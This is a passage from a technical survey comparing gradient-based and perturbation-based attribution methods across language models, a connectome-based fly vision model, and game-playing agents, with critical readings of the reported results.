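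### Log-odds and contrasts

The log-odds of a token, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, compare its probability with that of all other tokens together. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* shows that the gradient of the log-probability is $1 - p$ times the gradient of the log-odds, so the two differ only in length. In the click example, switching to log-odds restores the slopes of 2 and 0.5, so the button comes first again. The scores still don't reflect distance in pixels, which would also require weighting each digit by its place value.

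The paper applies this to finding which training documents taught a model a fact. That is a different question, but the arithmetic is similar because a document's score also combines many tokens. For one made-up fact, a document that taught it ranked 582nd out of 1,000 under the usual loss and first under the log-odds. In a harder test with many distracting documents, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents with the usual loss and 35% with log-odds. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the log-odds result to 100%, so changing the target solved only part of the problem.

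A *contrastive* target is the difference between two logits, $z_y - z_c$, where $c$ is an alternative the experimenter picks. It doesn't use a probability, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the final softmax saturates. With only two possible tokens, it equals the log-odds. Any change that affects both logits equally cancels out, as in the earlier cat and dog classifier example.

To find out why the model chose one button over the other on the screen with two Submit buttons, an experimenter could contrast the first digits of the two positions, 1 and 8. This avoids averaging the positions. The contrast must be made at the first digit where the two answers differ, which is the second digit for buttons at columns 523 and 567, and a digit of the y coordinate for buttons in the same column.

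Both targets address saturation only in the model's last step, but a network can also saturate in earlier steps. Most language models contain many *attention heads*, which let each position in a text draw information from earlier positions, with weights set by a softmax. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives a certain piece of text a weight of about 0.000000002. A different text in the same place would raise the weight to almost 1 and change the output. Near the original text, small changes to the input barely affect the logits, so they barely affect log-odds or contrasts either. Real models may rarely be so extreme. In Qwen3-8B, each of the 11,746 pieces of text that the output used had a weight of at least 0.01 in at least 11 heads.

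### Whether second derivatives help

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* takes another approach to vanishing gradients by combining second derivatives with masking one word at a time. It measures the size of the entries that involve a word in the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the log-probability, and adds the effect of masking that word, giving the two equal weight. It then multiplies the sum by a measure of how much attention leads from the word to the output.

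On GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, HETA's reported score was 10.3 on a test that perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how far the predictions shift. The next best method scored 2.05, and IG scored 1.87. HETA's lead was much smaller on standard tests that delete or insert the highest-scoring words. With the same model and dataset, it scored 0.60 and 0.51, against 0.59 and 0.49 for the runner-up. Since HETA led by only a few per cent on these tests, its fivefold lead on the first suggests that the first test exaggerates the difference.

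A third result is hard to interpret because the reported values, between 4.25 and 5.10, are higher than the paper's own definition allows. The paper combines an irrelevant passage with one that contains the answer to a question, then subtracts the share of attribution on the irrelevant passage from the share on the useful words. HETA's scores are never negative and the shares add up to 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1.

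In experiments that removed parts of the method, second derivatives alone scored 2.89 on the perturbation measure and masking alone scored 2.23, while the full method scored 9.78. (The main results for the same model average only 7.8 over the three datasets.) In a test that swaps internal values between two contexts, the full method placed a piece of the real evidence among its top five words in 86% of cases. This fell to 77% without second derivatives and 73% without masking. Second derivatives seem to help on average, though less than masking does in this test.

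As with the step functions, second derivatives add nothing where the output is exactly constant. This applies to the token the model picks and to HETA's motivating example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the input (0, 0), where every derivative is zero. The paper justifies using second derivatives with a Taylor expansion, a formula that reconstructs a change in output from derivatives. But the formula uses the second derivative at an unknown point between the original and changed inputs, while the method computes it at the original input. A ReLU also has no second derivative at its kink, so the formula doesn't apply when the change in input crosses the kink.

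Saturation is a milder condition, but second derivatives also shrink toward zero there. The table gives the derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the logit gap in a two-token model. The last column shows how far the log-probability falls if a change in the input reverses the gap, so that the model picks the other token.

| Probability of the chosen token | First derivative | Second derivative | Fall when the gap reverses |
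|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.09 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.0099 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.000999 | 6.9 |

The first and second derivatives both shrink as the model becomes more confident, while the effect of an input change that flips its answer grows. The same holds for larger vocabularies, because every part of the Hessian contains the probability left for other tokens. When a confident answer depends on one word, HETA can therefore still detect that word by masking it.

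Second derivatives are useful at a smooth peak or valley. The function $x^2$ has a slope of zero at $x = 0$, but its second derivative there is 2, which shows that any step away from zero changes the output. The blind points in the previous section were smooth peaks or valleys like this one.

### Explaining wrong words

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied contrastive targets to mistakes that models made in ordinary benchmarks. In one case, a model was asked to write an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, but it wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The target was the logit of the comma minus the logit of "and", a word that would have continued the sentence correctly.

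The study compared plain gradients with two versions of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Like plain gradients, this method takes a single backward pass, but it replaces some of the true derivatives with rules that its designers chose. For the itinerary, plain gradients highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while relevance propagation highlighted "not allowed" and "commas".

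Tan and colleagues compared the methods on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first.

| Method | Failures fixed | Tokens masked on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 96.7% | 3.7 |
| Relevance propagation, CP-LRP | 100% | 2.0 |
| Relevance propagation, AttnLRP | 100% | 1.7 |

Gradients failed in only two of the 60 cases, so an ordinary derivative can find relevant words when its target is suitable, but they needed about twice as many masked tokens. A case counted as "fixed" when the wrong token lost first place, so the model may have replaced it with another wrong one. The comparison did not include randomly chosen tokens or removal scores, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was.

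Good contrasts were hard to find. Tan and colleagues used a contrast only if replacing the wrong token with the alternative corrected the model's answer and the two tokens' logits differed by more than 1. Only 17.0% to 40.7% of failures, depending on the benchmark, met both conditions. In most of the others, no single-token replacement would have corrected the answer. Finding a contrast may be easier for a click, because someone who knows where the button is can write down the correct digits. When several alternatives were plausible, the choice had a moderate effect. In 12 cases tested with other contrasts, an average of 7.5 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same.

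Attribution to the input also explained little about arithmetic. After writing that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4, a model continued with the digit 0 where it should have written 1. Even a graph of how influence moved between layers showed no clear reason for the error. The relevant computation probably happened inside the model's layers, and highlighting parts of the question doesn't explain it. A model can get a click position directly from the screenshot, unlike the digit here, but if it calculates the position, for instance as the point halfway between two icons, it could make the same kind of mistake.

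### Taking text away

Removing a piece of text is a finite change, so the bound on gradients doesn't apply. If a single sentence determines an answer, deleting it can lower the answer's probability from 0.999 to nearly zero, which is a large drop in log-probability. Usually, the software removes the text, keeps the recorded answer, and computes the probability the model now assigns to that answer. This takes one run per removal, without generating new text.

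Xu and colleagues tested removal as a way to identify which data in a prompt influenced a language model's answer. Programs often insert several pieces of data into a prompt, such as a user's question and a retrieved document. A security tool may need to trace their influence because some come from untrusted sources. The test set contained thousands of these pieces from 2,103 families of open-source projects. Three other language models read each prompt and answer and classified whether the answer reflected a given piece. Xu and colleagues treated the majority vote as the correct label.

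The Sightline method uses neither gradients nor removal. It records each attention head's weights on a piece of text while the model processes the answer. A simple statistical model, fitted to labelled examples, then turns these weights into a score. Attention weights don't contain the factor $1 - p$, because the network computes them before the final softmax. But a head can attend strongly to a text without using it, so the labelled examples are essential.

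The table shows the range of results across four language models for two difficult kinds of case. Each percentage is the chance that a text the answer used scores higher than one it did not use, so 50% is no better than guessing. Geometric Information Flow, the gradient method in the table, estimates how much a small change in the text would alter the model's predicted probabilities.

| Method | Most confident fifth of outputs | Text repeated twice more |
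|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Geometric Information Flow) | 62.5–75.3% | 62.6–73.7% |
| Removal of one piece | 84.2–88.9% | 54.0–68.8% |
| Sightline | 90.9–96.0% | 99.0–100.0% |

On confident outputs, removal was clearly better than the gradient method, as the mathematics suggests. Some of the gap may arise because the test pools thousands of calls. A gradient score that ranks the texts correctly within one call can still be too small compared with scores from a less confident call.

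Repetition reverses the order. Removal scored 92.9% to 96.6% before Xu and colleagues added the extra copies. The copies can replace each other, and Xu and colleagues prove that the removal score is exactly zero when the copies are fully interchangeable. Prompts for a screen-reading agent could easily contain such copies, for example if "click Submit" appears in both the system's instructions and the user's message. Deleting all copies together would reveal their influence, but the experimenter has to recognise them first, and two differently worded sentences can give the same instruction.

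Methods that remove many random combinations of text handle this better, though not reliably. One of them, ContextCite, fits a linear model to the effects of 32 random removals and scored between 64.9% and 90.4% on the repeated text.

Sightline has an advantage in these comparisons because it learned from the same kind of labels used in the test. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the other methods the same labels and some basic facts about each call, such as the length of the answer, but those methods still did worse on ordinary cases. On one of the four models, which replaces most attention layers with a different mechanism, removal was not significantly worse than Sightline on confident outputs. Sightline's score is also narrower, because it estimates only whether an answer used a piece of text, not whether the text moved a click by one pixel or by 500.

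### Letting the model answer again

An experimenter can measure how far the click moves by changing the input, letting the model write a new answer, and computing the distance between the old and new positions. If covering the Submit button changes the answer from (523, 217) to (118, 640), the click has moved 586 pixels. This method treats the digits as a position, so a change from 500 to 499 counts as one pixel. It needs no access to the logits, and it works when the probabilities have two peaks because it compares actual clicks rather than averages.

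Generating a new answer takes longer than scoring an existing one, because the model produces its tokens one at a time. If the software samples tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one, the experimenter also has to average over repeated runs, as with the Atari game that behaved randomly.

Replacing a piece of text in only one way may also miss a real influence. Xu and colleagues replaced pieces of text in several ways and had Qwen3-8B generate new answers. For 84 pieces, the first replacement left the answer unchanged, but a different one changed it.

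Distance in pixels isn't always the right measure either. If the button is 60 pixels wide, a click that moves 20 pixels may still hit it, while a click near the edge may miss after moving only two. An experimenter who cares about what the click does should record which button it lands on, if any. Some changes to the input leave no position to compare. If the button is covered, the model may write that it cannot find one, and the experimenter has to count that as a separate outcome.

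## A model of fly vision in which every connection was tested

Re-running a language model shows what one change to the screenshot does, but nobody can test every possible change. In a smaller network, an experimenter can test every connection. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) does this for a model of the fruit fly's motion vision and compares the measured effects with gradient-based estimates. The model's output is continuous, so any errors in the estimates cannot come from discretisation.

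### The fly and its 604 connections

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built the model, flyvis, from a map of the wiring between a fly's neurons (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). The model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. The map determines which types connect, and training on an animated film set 604 connection strengths, one for each pair of connected types. Dhawan calls each strength a connection, although it controls many contacts between individual neurons. A decoder uses the neurons' activity to estimate the direction and speed of motion in each part of the picture.

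Dhawan tested ten trained copies of flyvis on two behaviours, which makes 20 cases. In the first behaviour, forward motion, the model sees moving stripes, and the output is how much motion it reports in the true direction. In the second, reversed motion, the stripes swap light and dark at every step, and all ten copies report motion in the opposite direction. The output is the strength of that reversed motion. If $M_{\text{clean}}$ is the normal output and $M_{\setminus j}$ is the output after replacing connection $j$, the effect of the connection is

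$$e_j = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\setminus j}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

so a replacement that lowers the output from 10 to 7 has an effect of 0.3. One kind of replacement takes 12,080 runs across the 20 cases. Dhawan ran each test three times, since calculations on graphics processors vary slightly. The repeats always agreed on the 20 largest effects, and the rank correlation between them never fell below 0.98.

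The three kinds of replacement substitute different values for the current that a connection carries. The first uses zero. The second, the *held-out mean*, uses the connection's average current over films of stripes moving in other directions. The third, the *counterfactual*, uses the current from the other behaviour, frame by frame. Only about six of the 20 most influential connections stayed in the top 20 under all three, so the correct attribution depends heavily on the replacement.

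Dhawan also tried the average current over the film being tested, but this average still carries information about the film. Sets of typically four or five intact connections seemed to reproduce the model's behaviour when this average replaced the current in all the others. Most of these sets contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the decoder.

### Estimating a replacement from a slope

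Researchers call this kind of test *activation patching* when they replace an internal value with one from another run. It needs a new run for every connection, and even GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has on the order of 10,000 connections between its components, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed *edge attribution patching*, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. An edge is a connection between two components. If it carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ in the normal run and $e_{\text{corr}}$ in the other run, the estimated change in the output $L$ is

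$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

This estimate is the slope at the actual value multiplied by the size of the replacement. It is exact if the output changes linearly and can be far off if the output curves, as saliency was on the saturating exponential.

When Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with real patching on a small model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. They were also about twice as large as the real effects, because the output levelled off on the way to the replacement value. The method still recovered known circuits about as well as a slower method based on real patching.

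For flyvis, the estimate depends on the replacement. Let $w_j$ be a connection's strength, $x$ the input to the receiving neurons, and $r_j$ the replacement current. The estimated fall in output is

$$M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\setminus j} \approx w_j\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j} - \left\langle \frac{\partial M}{\partial x},\, r_j \right\rangle$$

The first term estimates the effect of removing the connection, and the second subtracts what the replacement current restores. When the replacement current is zero, the second term is zero.

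Suppose an output is the sum of a steady current of 10 and three times a second current that varies between −1 and 1 with the stimulus. When the second current is 1, the output is 13. Setting each current to zero in turn lowers the output by 10 and 3, respectively. Replacing each with its average, 10 for the first and 0 for the second, lowers it by 0 and 3. The slopes are 1 and 3 in both tests, and both sets of effects are correct, but the ranking of the two currents reverses.

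### Matching the estimate to the intervention

The table gives Dhawan's results for IG and edge attribution patching (EAP). A rank correlation of 1 means that a method ranks all 604 connections in the same order as their measured effects. AUROC is the chance that one of the 20 most influential connections scores higher than one of the other 584, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is the share of a method's top 20 that is also in the true top 20.

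| Method | Attribution assumes | Intervention uses | Rank correlation, forward | Rank correlation, reversed | AUROC | Top 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| IG | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| IG | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| IG | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
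| IG | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |
| EAP | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| EAP | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| EAP | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| EAP | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| EAP | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |

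When the attribution and the intervention both set connections to zero, the rank correlations for forward motion are 0.777 for IG and 0.900 for EAP. If the intervention instead sets connections to the held-out mean, the correlations fall to 0.122 and 0.190. The network and its gradients are unchanged, but the attribution still estimates the effect of setting connections to zero. Rebuilding EAP for the held-out mean raises its correlation to 0.884.

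The mismatched scores still rank many of the important connections highly. IG's AUROC of 0.918 means that a connection in the true top 20 has, on average, about 48 less influential ones ranked above it. About nine of IG's top 20 connections are in the true top 20, compared with 13 for matched EAP and fewer than one for a random choice. But the mismatched scores also correlate poorly with measured effects among the influential connections. Among the top 100 by measured effect, EAP's correlation was 0.132 when mismatched and 0.783 when matched.

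Finite interventions are not always necessary, since a backward pass on this smooth output gave nearly the same ranking as 604 re-runs. With a mismatched baseline, however, IG ranked the full set of connections about as badly as it would on a flat output. Its correlation on reversed motion was 0.007, no better than giving every connection a score of zero. A flat output would be worse for finding the most influential connections, because all-zero scores can't distinguish one connection from another.

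EAP beats IG even though EAP uses a single slope and IG averages many. This is probably because Dhawan's version of IG scales all 604 strengths together, while the interventions change one connection at a time. For example, suppose the output is $w_1w_2w_3 + 0.4w_4$ and every strength is 1. The first three connections form a chain, so cutting any one of them lowers the output by 1, while cutting the fourth lowers it by 0.4. EAP gives exactly these scores. IG gives 0.33 to each connection in the chain and 0.4 to the fourth, so it ranks the least influential connection first.

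IG's scores in this example add up to 1.4, the full output, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem. The same was true in flyvis, where the total for the held-out mean was typically off by about 0.6% of the output.

Dhawan had predicted that both methods would do badly at finding the important connections for reversed motion, with an AUROC of 0.75 or less in at least six of the ten copies. The average AUROC was about 0.94. Reversed motion is still the weaker test, because in six copies it is at most about 2% as strong as forward motion. The results come from a single architecture, so the size of the mismatch effect may differ in others.

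### What single replacements miss

Even a perfect ranking of connections by their individual effects doesn't identify a set that can work alone, because each effect is measured with all the other connections intact. Dhawan kept the connections with the largest measured effects and set the rest to zero, and typically had to keep 320 of the 604 before the model reproduced its original behaviour on at least six of eight films.

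Another experiment in *FlyHack* shows how a discrete score can hamper a perturbation method. Dhawan searched for connections that restore the direction preferences of eight motion-sensitive cell types, with a target of at least six restored. Adding one connection at a time failed to reach the target within 60 additions in any of the ten copies. The score counts restored cell types, so it can stay the same even when a connection brings one closer to its normal preference, and the search then can't tell which additions help. Adding whole cell types, each with many connections, succeeded in six copies. Dhawan then pruned those sets and found that 13 to 31 added connections were enough, well under the limit of 60. The one-at-a-time search probably failed because its steps were too small to change the count, as with the small cuts in the column function.

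### Smooth outputs with misleading slopes

Gradients can also fail on smooth outputs, even when the baseline is right. One reason is that training pushes a network towards a low point of its loss, where the slope is close to zero. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) used gradients to estimate how much the loss of a small trained transformer would change if each component were replaced with its average. The correlations between these first-order estimates and the measured effects were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585 in five training runs. McCann explains that the remaining gradient is mostly noise from the particular batch of examples, while the replacement moves the network far from the low point.

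On Pythia-70m, a larger language model, the correlation was 0.05 for the first-order estimate and 0.98 for IG, though this comparison covers only six components. McCann's IG moves one component at a time from its average to its actual value, so completeness guarantees that it matches the measured effect, apart from numerical error. McCann therefore treats the match as a check on the calculation. This version of IG saves no computation, because it needs 32 gradients for each component, while replacing the component takes one new run.

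Changing the output being explained may solve the problem with less computation. Syed and colleagues avoided explaining the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is zero before any replacement and can't go lower, so every gradient there is zero even though the function is smooth. In flyvis, Dhawan explained the reported motion, whose gradient need not vanish after training, instead of the training loss.

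Curvature is a related problem. Zhang and Wang (2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*) trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a replacement. Curvature at the replaced component predicts almost nothing. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest measured effect but ranked 27th by the first-order estimate. They also tested IG with each head moving separately. On a task about names, this reduced the error for GPT-2's five most influential components from 18% to 3% of the range of effects. On factual questions with Pythia-410M, it reduced the error only from 69% to 64%, and a second-order method also left it at 64%. IG along the correct path should approach the measured effect, so the path may not have matched the intervention there either.

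Redundancy can also make gradients a poor match for the effects of removing components one at a time. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye then compared the size of each component's weight gradients with the accuracy lost after replacing that component's output with an average. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. On sorting, gradients tended to overstate the importance of attention heads in the second layer and understate the importance of those in the last.

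Removing one of the overrated components lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that single removals predict, but that ratio compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component. There were about 3.5 overrated heads per model, so the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss is about four times that.

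Removing one component at a time misses what the components do together, as with the two smoke detectors, so the large gradients may not be entirely wrong. Ye's comparison is also between different quantities. A weight gradient measures how the smooth loss responds to a small change in the weights, while the removal test counts the lists the model gets exactly right.

First-order estimates are more reliable in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares them with real patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the rank correlation between the estimates and the patching results was 0.972. In π0.5, changing the direction words in an instruction had a negative effect, but the estimate for it was the largest positive effect of any change tested.

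Running a few real interventions can show how far to trust the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure a sample of components exactly and shift the other estimates by the median error in the sample. They use the remaining runs to measure the components with the largest estimates. On single prompts, this lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the components with the largest estimates. When they averaged effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error.

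## Game-playing agents that choose among a few actions

The fly model outputs a continuous quantity, but a program that plays *Breakout* must choose one of four moves: do nothing, fire a new ball, go left or go right (Helmboldt, 2022, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). Researchers call such a program an *agent*. Its neural network takes the screen as input and computes a score for each move. Often the score is a *Q-value*, an estimate of the future reward if the agent makes that move, and the agent picks the move with the largest Q-value.

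The game draws its state as an image, the network turns the image into a score for each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest score. The first step is discrete because an object's column is an integer index, as in the Atari emulator, and the last is discrete because the agent selects a single action. Only the middle step has a useful derivative, so gradient methods can explain the scores in terms of pixels but can't explain the choice of move or attribute anything to the game's state. Perturbation methods could cover all three steps, but the best-known ones for game agents also cover only the middle one.

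### Blurring a patch of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, wanted to replace the gradient maps that researchers then used for game agents, which they found hard to interpret. The trouble was not the zero-gradient problem, since the scores are continuous. They argued that a gradient can point towards changes in the picture that have no visual meaning. They therefore chose a change that a person can picture, which is to blur a small region:

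$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $I_t$ is the current frame, $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a round spot centred on pixel $(i,j)$ that fades with distance, falling to about 61% of its peak five pixels away. Near the centre the result is almost entirely the blurred copy, and far away it is the original frame. If the spot covers the ball in *Pong*, the ball blurs and its position becomes less certain.

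They then run the network on the altered frame and measure how much its scores change:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, one for each move, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with only the latest one blurred. Using logits gave sharper maps than using probabilities. A spot on every fifth pixel in each direction is enough, which comes to 256 blurred copies of an 80-by-80 frame. A second map uses the same formula for the network's estimate of how well the game is going.

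The difference between the two lists of logits approximates their slope in the direction of the blur. Squaring the difference removes its sign, so the map doesn't show whether a region supports a move or counts against it.

In *Pong*, a strong agent had learned a shot that its opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the maps gave its own paddle a high score and the approaching ball almost none. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and hardly needed to watch the ball. The ball's low score may have another explanation, because the agent also has a memory of earlier frames, which the blur leaves intact. If the network can work out the ball's position from that memory, blurring the ball in the latest frame has little effect.

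### Scores for a single move

The formula adds up the changes for every move, including those the agent didn't make. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but it gets a high score because removing it lowers the value of every move. A black pawn on c6 also gets a high score because removing it improves a different bishop move.

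Their method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into shares with a softmax and measures how far the chosen move's share falls. If $P(s,\hat a)$ is the share of the chosen move $\hat a$ in the original state $s$, and $s'$ is the altered state, then

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Removing the queen shifts all the Q-values by about the same amount, which leaves the shares alone, so $\Delta p$ is near zero. The second step deals with the pawn. SARFA computes the shares of the other moves among themselves and measures how far the alteration shifts them, using the KL divergence $D$. It then sets $K = 1/(1+D)$ and takes the harmonic mean, which is small if either number is small:

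$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The formula makes sense only if $\Delta p$ is positive, meaning that the alteration hurts the chosen move's standing.

SARFA's treatment of the pawn is debatable. If removing the pawn made the other bishop move the best one, Stockfish's choice depended on the pawn, but SARFA would lower the pawn's score because of the change that altered the choice.

Puri and colleagues also gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty players. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA's map, 41% with a map from Greydanus and colleagues' method, and 25% with a map from a third method, which measures the drop in the chosen move's Q-value. In the text, Puri and colleagues describe the third map as slightly better than none, which contradicts these figures. The study is better evidence of a map's usefulness than of its accuracy, because a map that helps people solve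 puzzles may still misrepresent how the engine chose its move.

### Patches that change the scores and patches that change the move

Suppose an agent scores going left at 1, staying at 2 and going right at 3, so it goes right. An experimenter hides three parts of the screen in turn.

| Hidden part | Left | Stay | Right | Move | Change over all moves | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 | Right | | |
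| Score display | 3 | 4 | 5 | Right | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| Wall | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | Right | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Ball | 1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | Stay | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Hiding the score display raises every move's score by 2, and the agent still goes right. Summing the changes across all moves ranks the display far above the other features. Hiding the ball changes the scores least, but it is the only change that alters the agent's move. SARFA correctly gives the score display zero importance, but it still ranks the wall slightly above the ball.

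SARFA's ranking also depends on the units of the scores, which act like the temperature in soft selection. Multiplying every score in the table by 10 doesn't change any of the agent's moves, but it changes $\Delta p$ from 0.29 to 0.21 for the wall and from 0.26 to 0.88 for the ball, which reverses their order. As the scores grow further, $\Delta p$ approaches 1 for a part whose removal changes the move and 0 for a part whose removal doesn't.

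An experimenter could record only whether the move changed, which gives the ball 1 and the other two parts 0. But a small blur rarely overturns a clear preference, so most maps would be blank. This record would also hide how close the agent came to switching when the wall was hidden. The original move's lead over its best rival shows both whether the move changed and how close it came to changing. The lead starts at 1, stays at 1 without the score display, falls to 0.2 without the wall, and falls to −0.2 without the ball, where the negative value means that the move changed. This is the contrastive target from the language models, except that the experimenter looks for the strongest rival again after each perturbation.

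### A benchmark from 2022

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) compared five perturbation methods on agents that play *Pac-Man*, *Space Invaders*, *Frostbite* and *Breakout*. The agents were deep Q-networks, a design from 2015. The methods were SARFA, the blur method, occlusion, RISE (which averages over random masks) and LIME (which here deletes groups of similar pixels).

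The first test replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same after the output layer is randomized is weak evidence of how the agent chooses. The blur method's maps changed little at this step. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but measuring only the chosen move's score largely fixed the problem. This supports Puri and colleagues' objection to summing over all the moves.

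The second test hides the whole screen and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels that a map ranks highest. A better map should make the chosen move's score rise sooner, so the test measures the area under the curve of that score. Huber and colleagues tracked two versions of the score. The first is the Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, whatever the agent does. The second is the *advantage*, the Q-value minus the average Q-value of all the moves, which reflects what the chosen move adds. In the table of moves above, the advantage of going right is 1, and it stays at 1 when the score display is hidden, even though the Q-value rises to 5.

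These are the average results for *Pac-Man* over 1,000 screens. Higher is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Map | Q-value, black cover | Q-value, noise cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
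| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (SLIC version) | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion did best on the Q-value and SARFA on the advantage, but only when the replacement the method used suited the one the test used. Black occlusion scored 3.08 when the test covered the screen in black, but scored below a random map when the test used noise. Grey occlusion showed the opposite pattern. Results for the fly model also depended on the replacement in this way.

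The ranking is less clear across the other games. With a black cover, SARFA ranked first on the advantage in three of the four games, and occlusion ranked first on the Q-value in only two. LIME ranked first in the remaining cases. With a noise cover, random maps narrowly beat all the methods in their original settings on the advantage in *Frostbite* and *Space Invaders*. Huber and colleagues had tuned those settings on this same test, trying 4,918 combinations, but found none that worked throughout.

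The *Pac-Man* maps match the distinction between the two quantities. Other methods often marked the displayed score, while none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected did. The displayed score indicates how well the game is going but not which way to turn. Still, the uncovering test tracks the agent's score for one move, not when the agent starts to choose that move, so a map can do well on the test without identifying what settled the choice.

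### Changing the game instead of the picture

*Breakout* players like to knock a hole through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above it and clears bricks quickly. Researchers have long said that trained agents learn to aim for such tunnels, and saliency maps seem to support this because they highlight the area around the gap. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim by mirroring the wall from left to right inside the game. An agent that recognises tunnels should show similar saliency around the new gap, but the pattern did not carry over, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. When they slid the wall sideways, saliency on the tunnel weakened to the left and strengthened to the right.

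The result undermines the map as evidence for a general tunnel-aiming skill. It doesn't show that the agent never aims at tunnels, because the test compared two maps rather than the agent's moves, and a network can learn to aim at a gap on only one side.

Atrey and colleagues did measure behaviour in their second case, *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. They froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward, often because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on how the score was altered. The score's saliency stayed much the same under all four alterations. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

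These results partly support the maps. Tampering with the display hurt the agent's play, so the agent did depend on it. But the maps could not show how the agent used the number, or how much a particular change would hurt its play.

In the third case, *Amidar*'s enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. For one of the five, saliency tended to fall with distance during ordinary play, with a correlation of −0.28. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy closer or farther away, the correlation shrank to −0.03, and it was close to zero for the others too. Gradient maps gave similar results in the two *Amidar* cases, so the problem comes from treating a measurement of pixels as evidence for a claim about the game, rather than from using derivatives.

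### Pictures the game never draws

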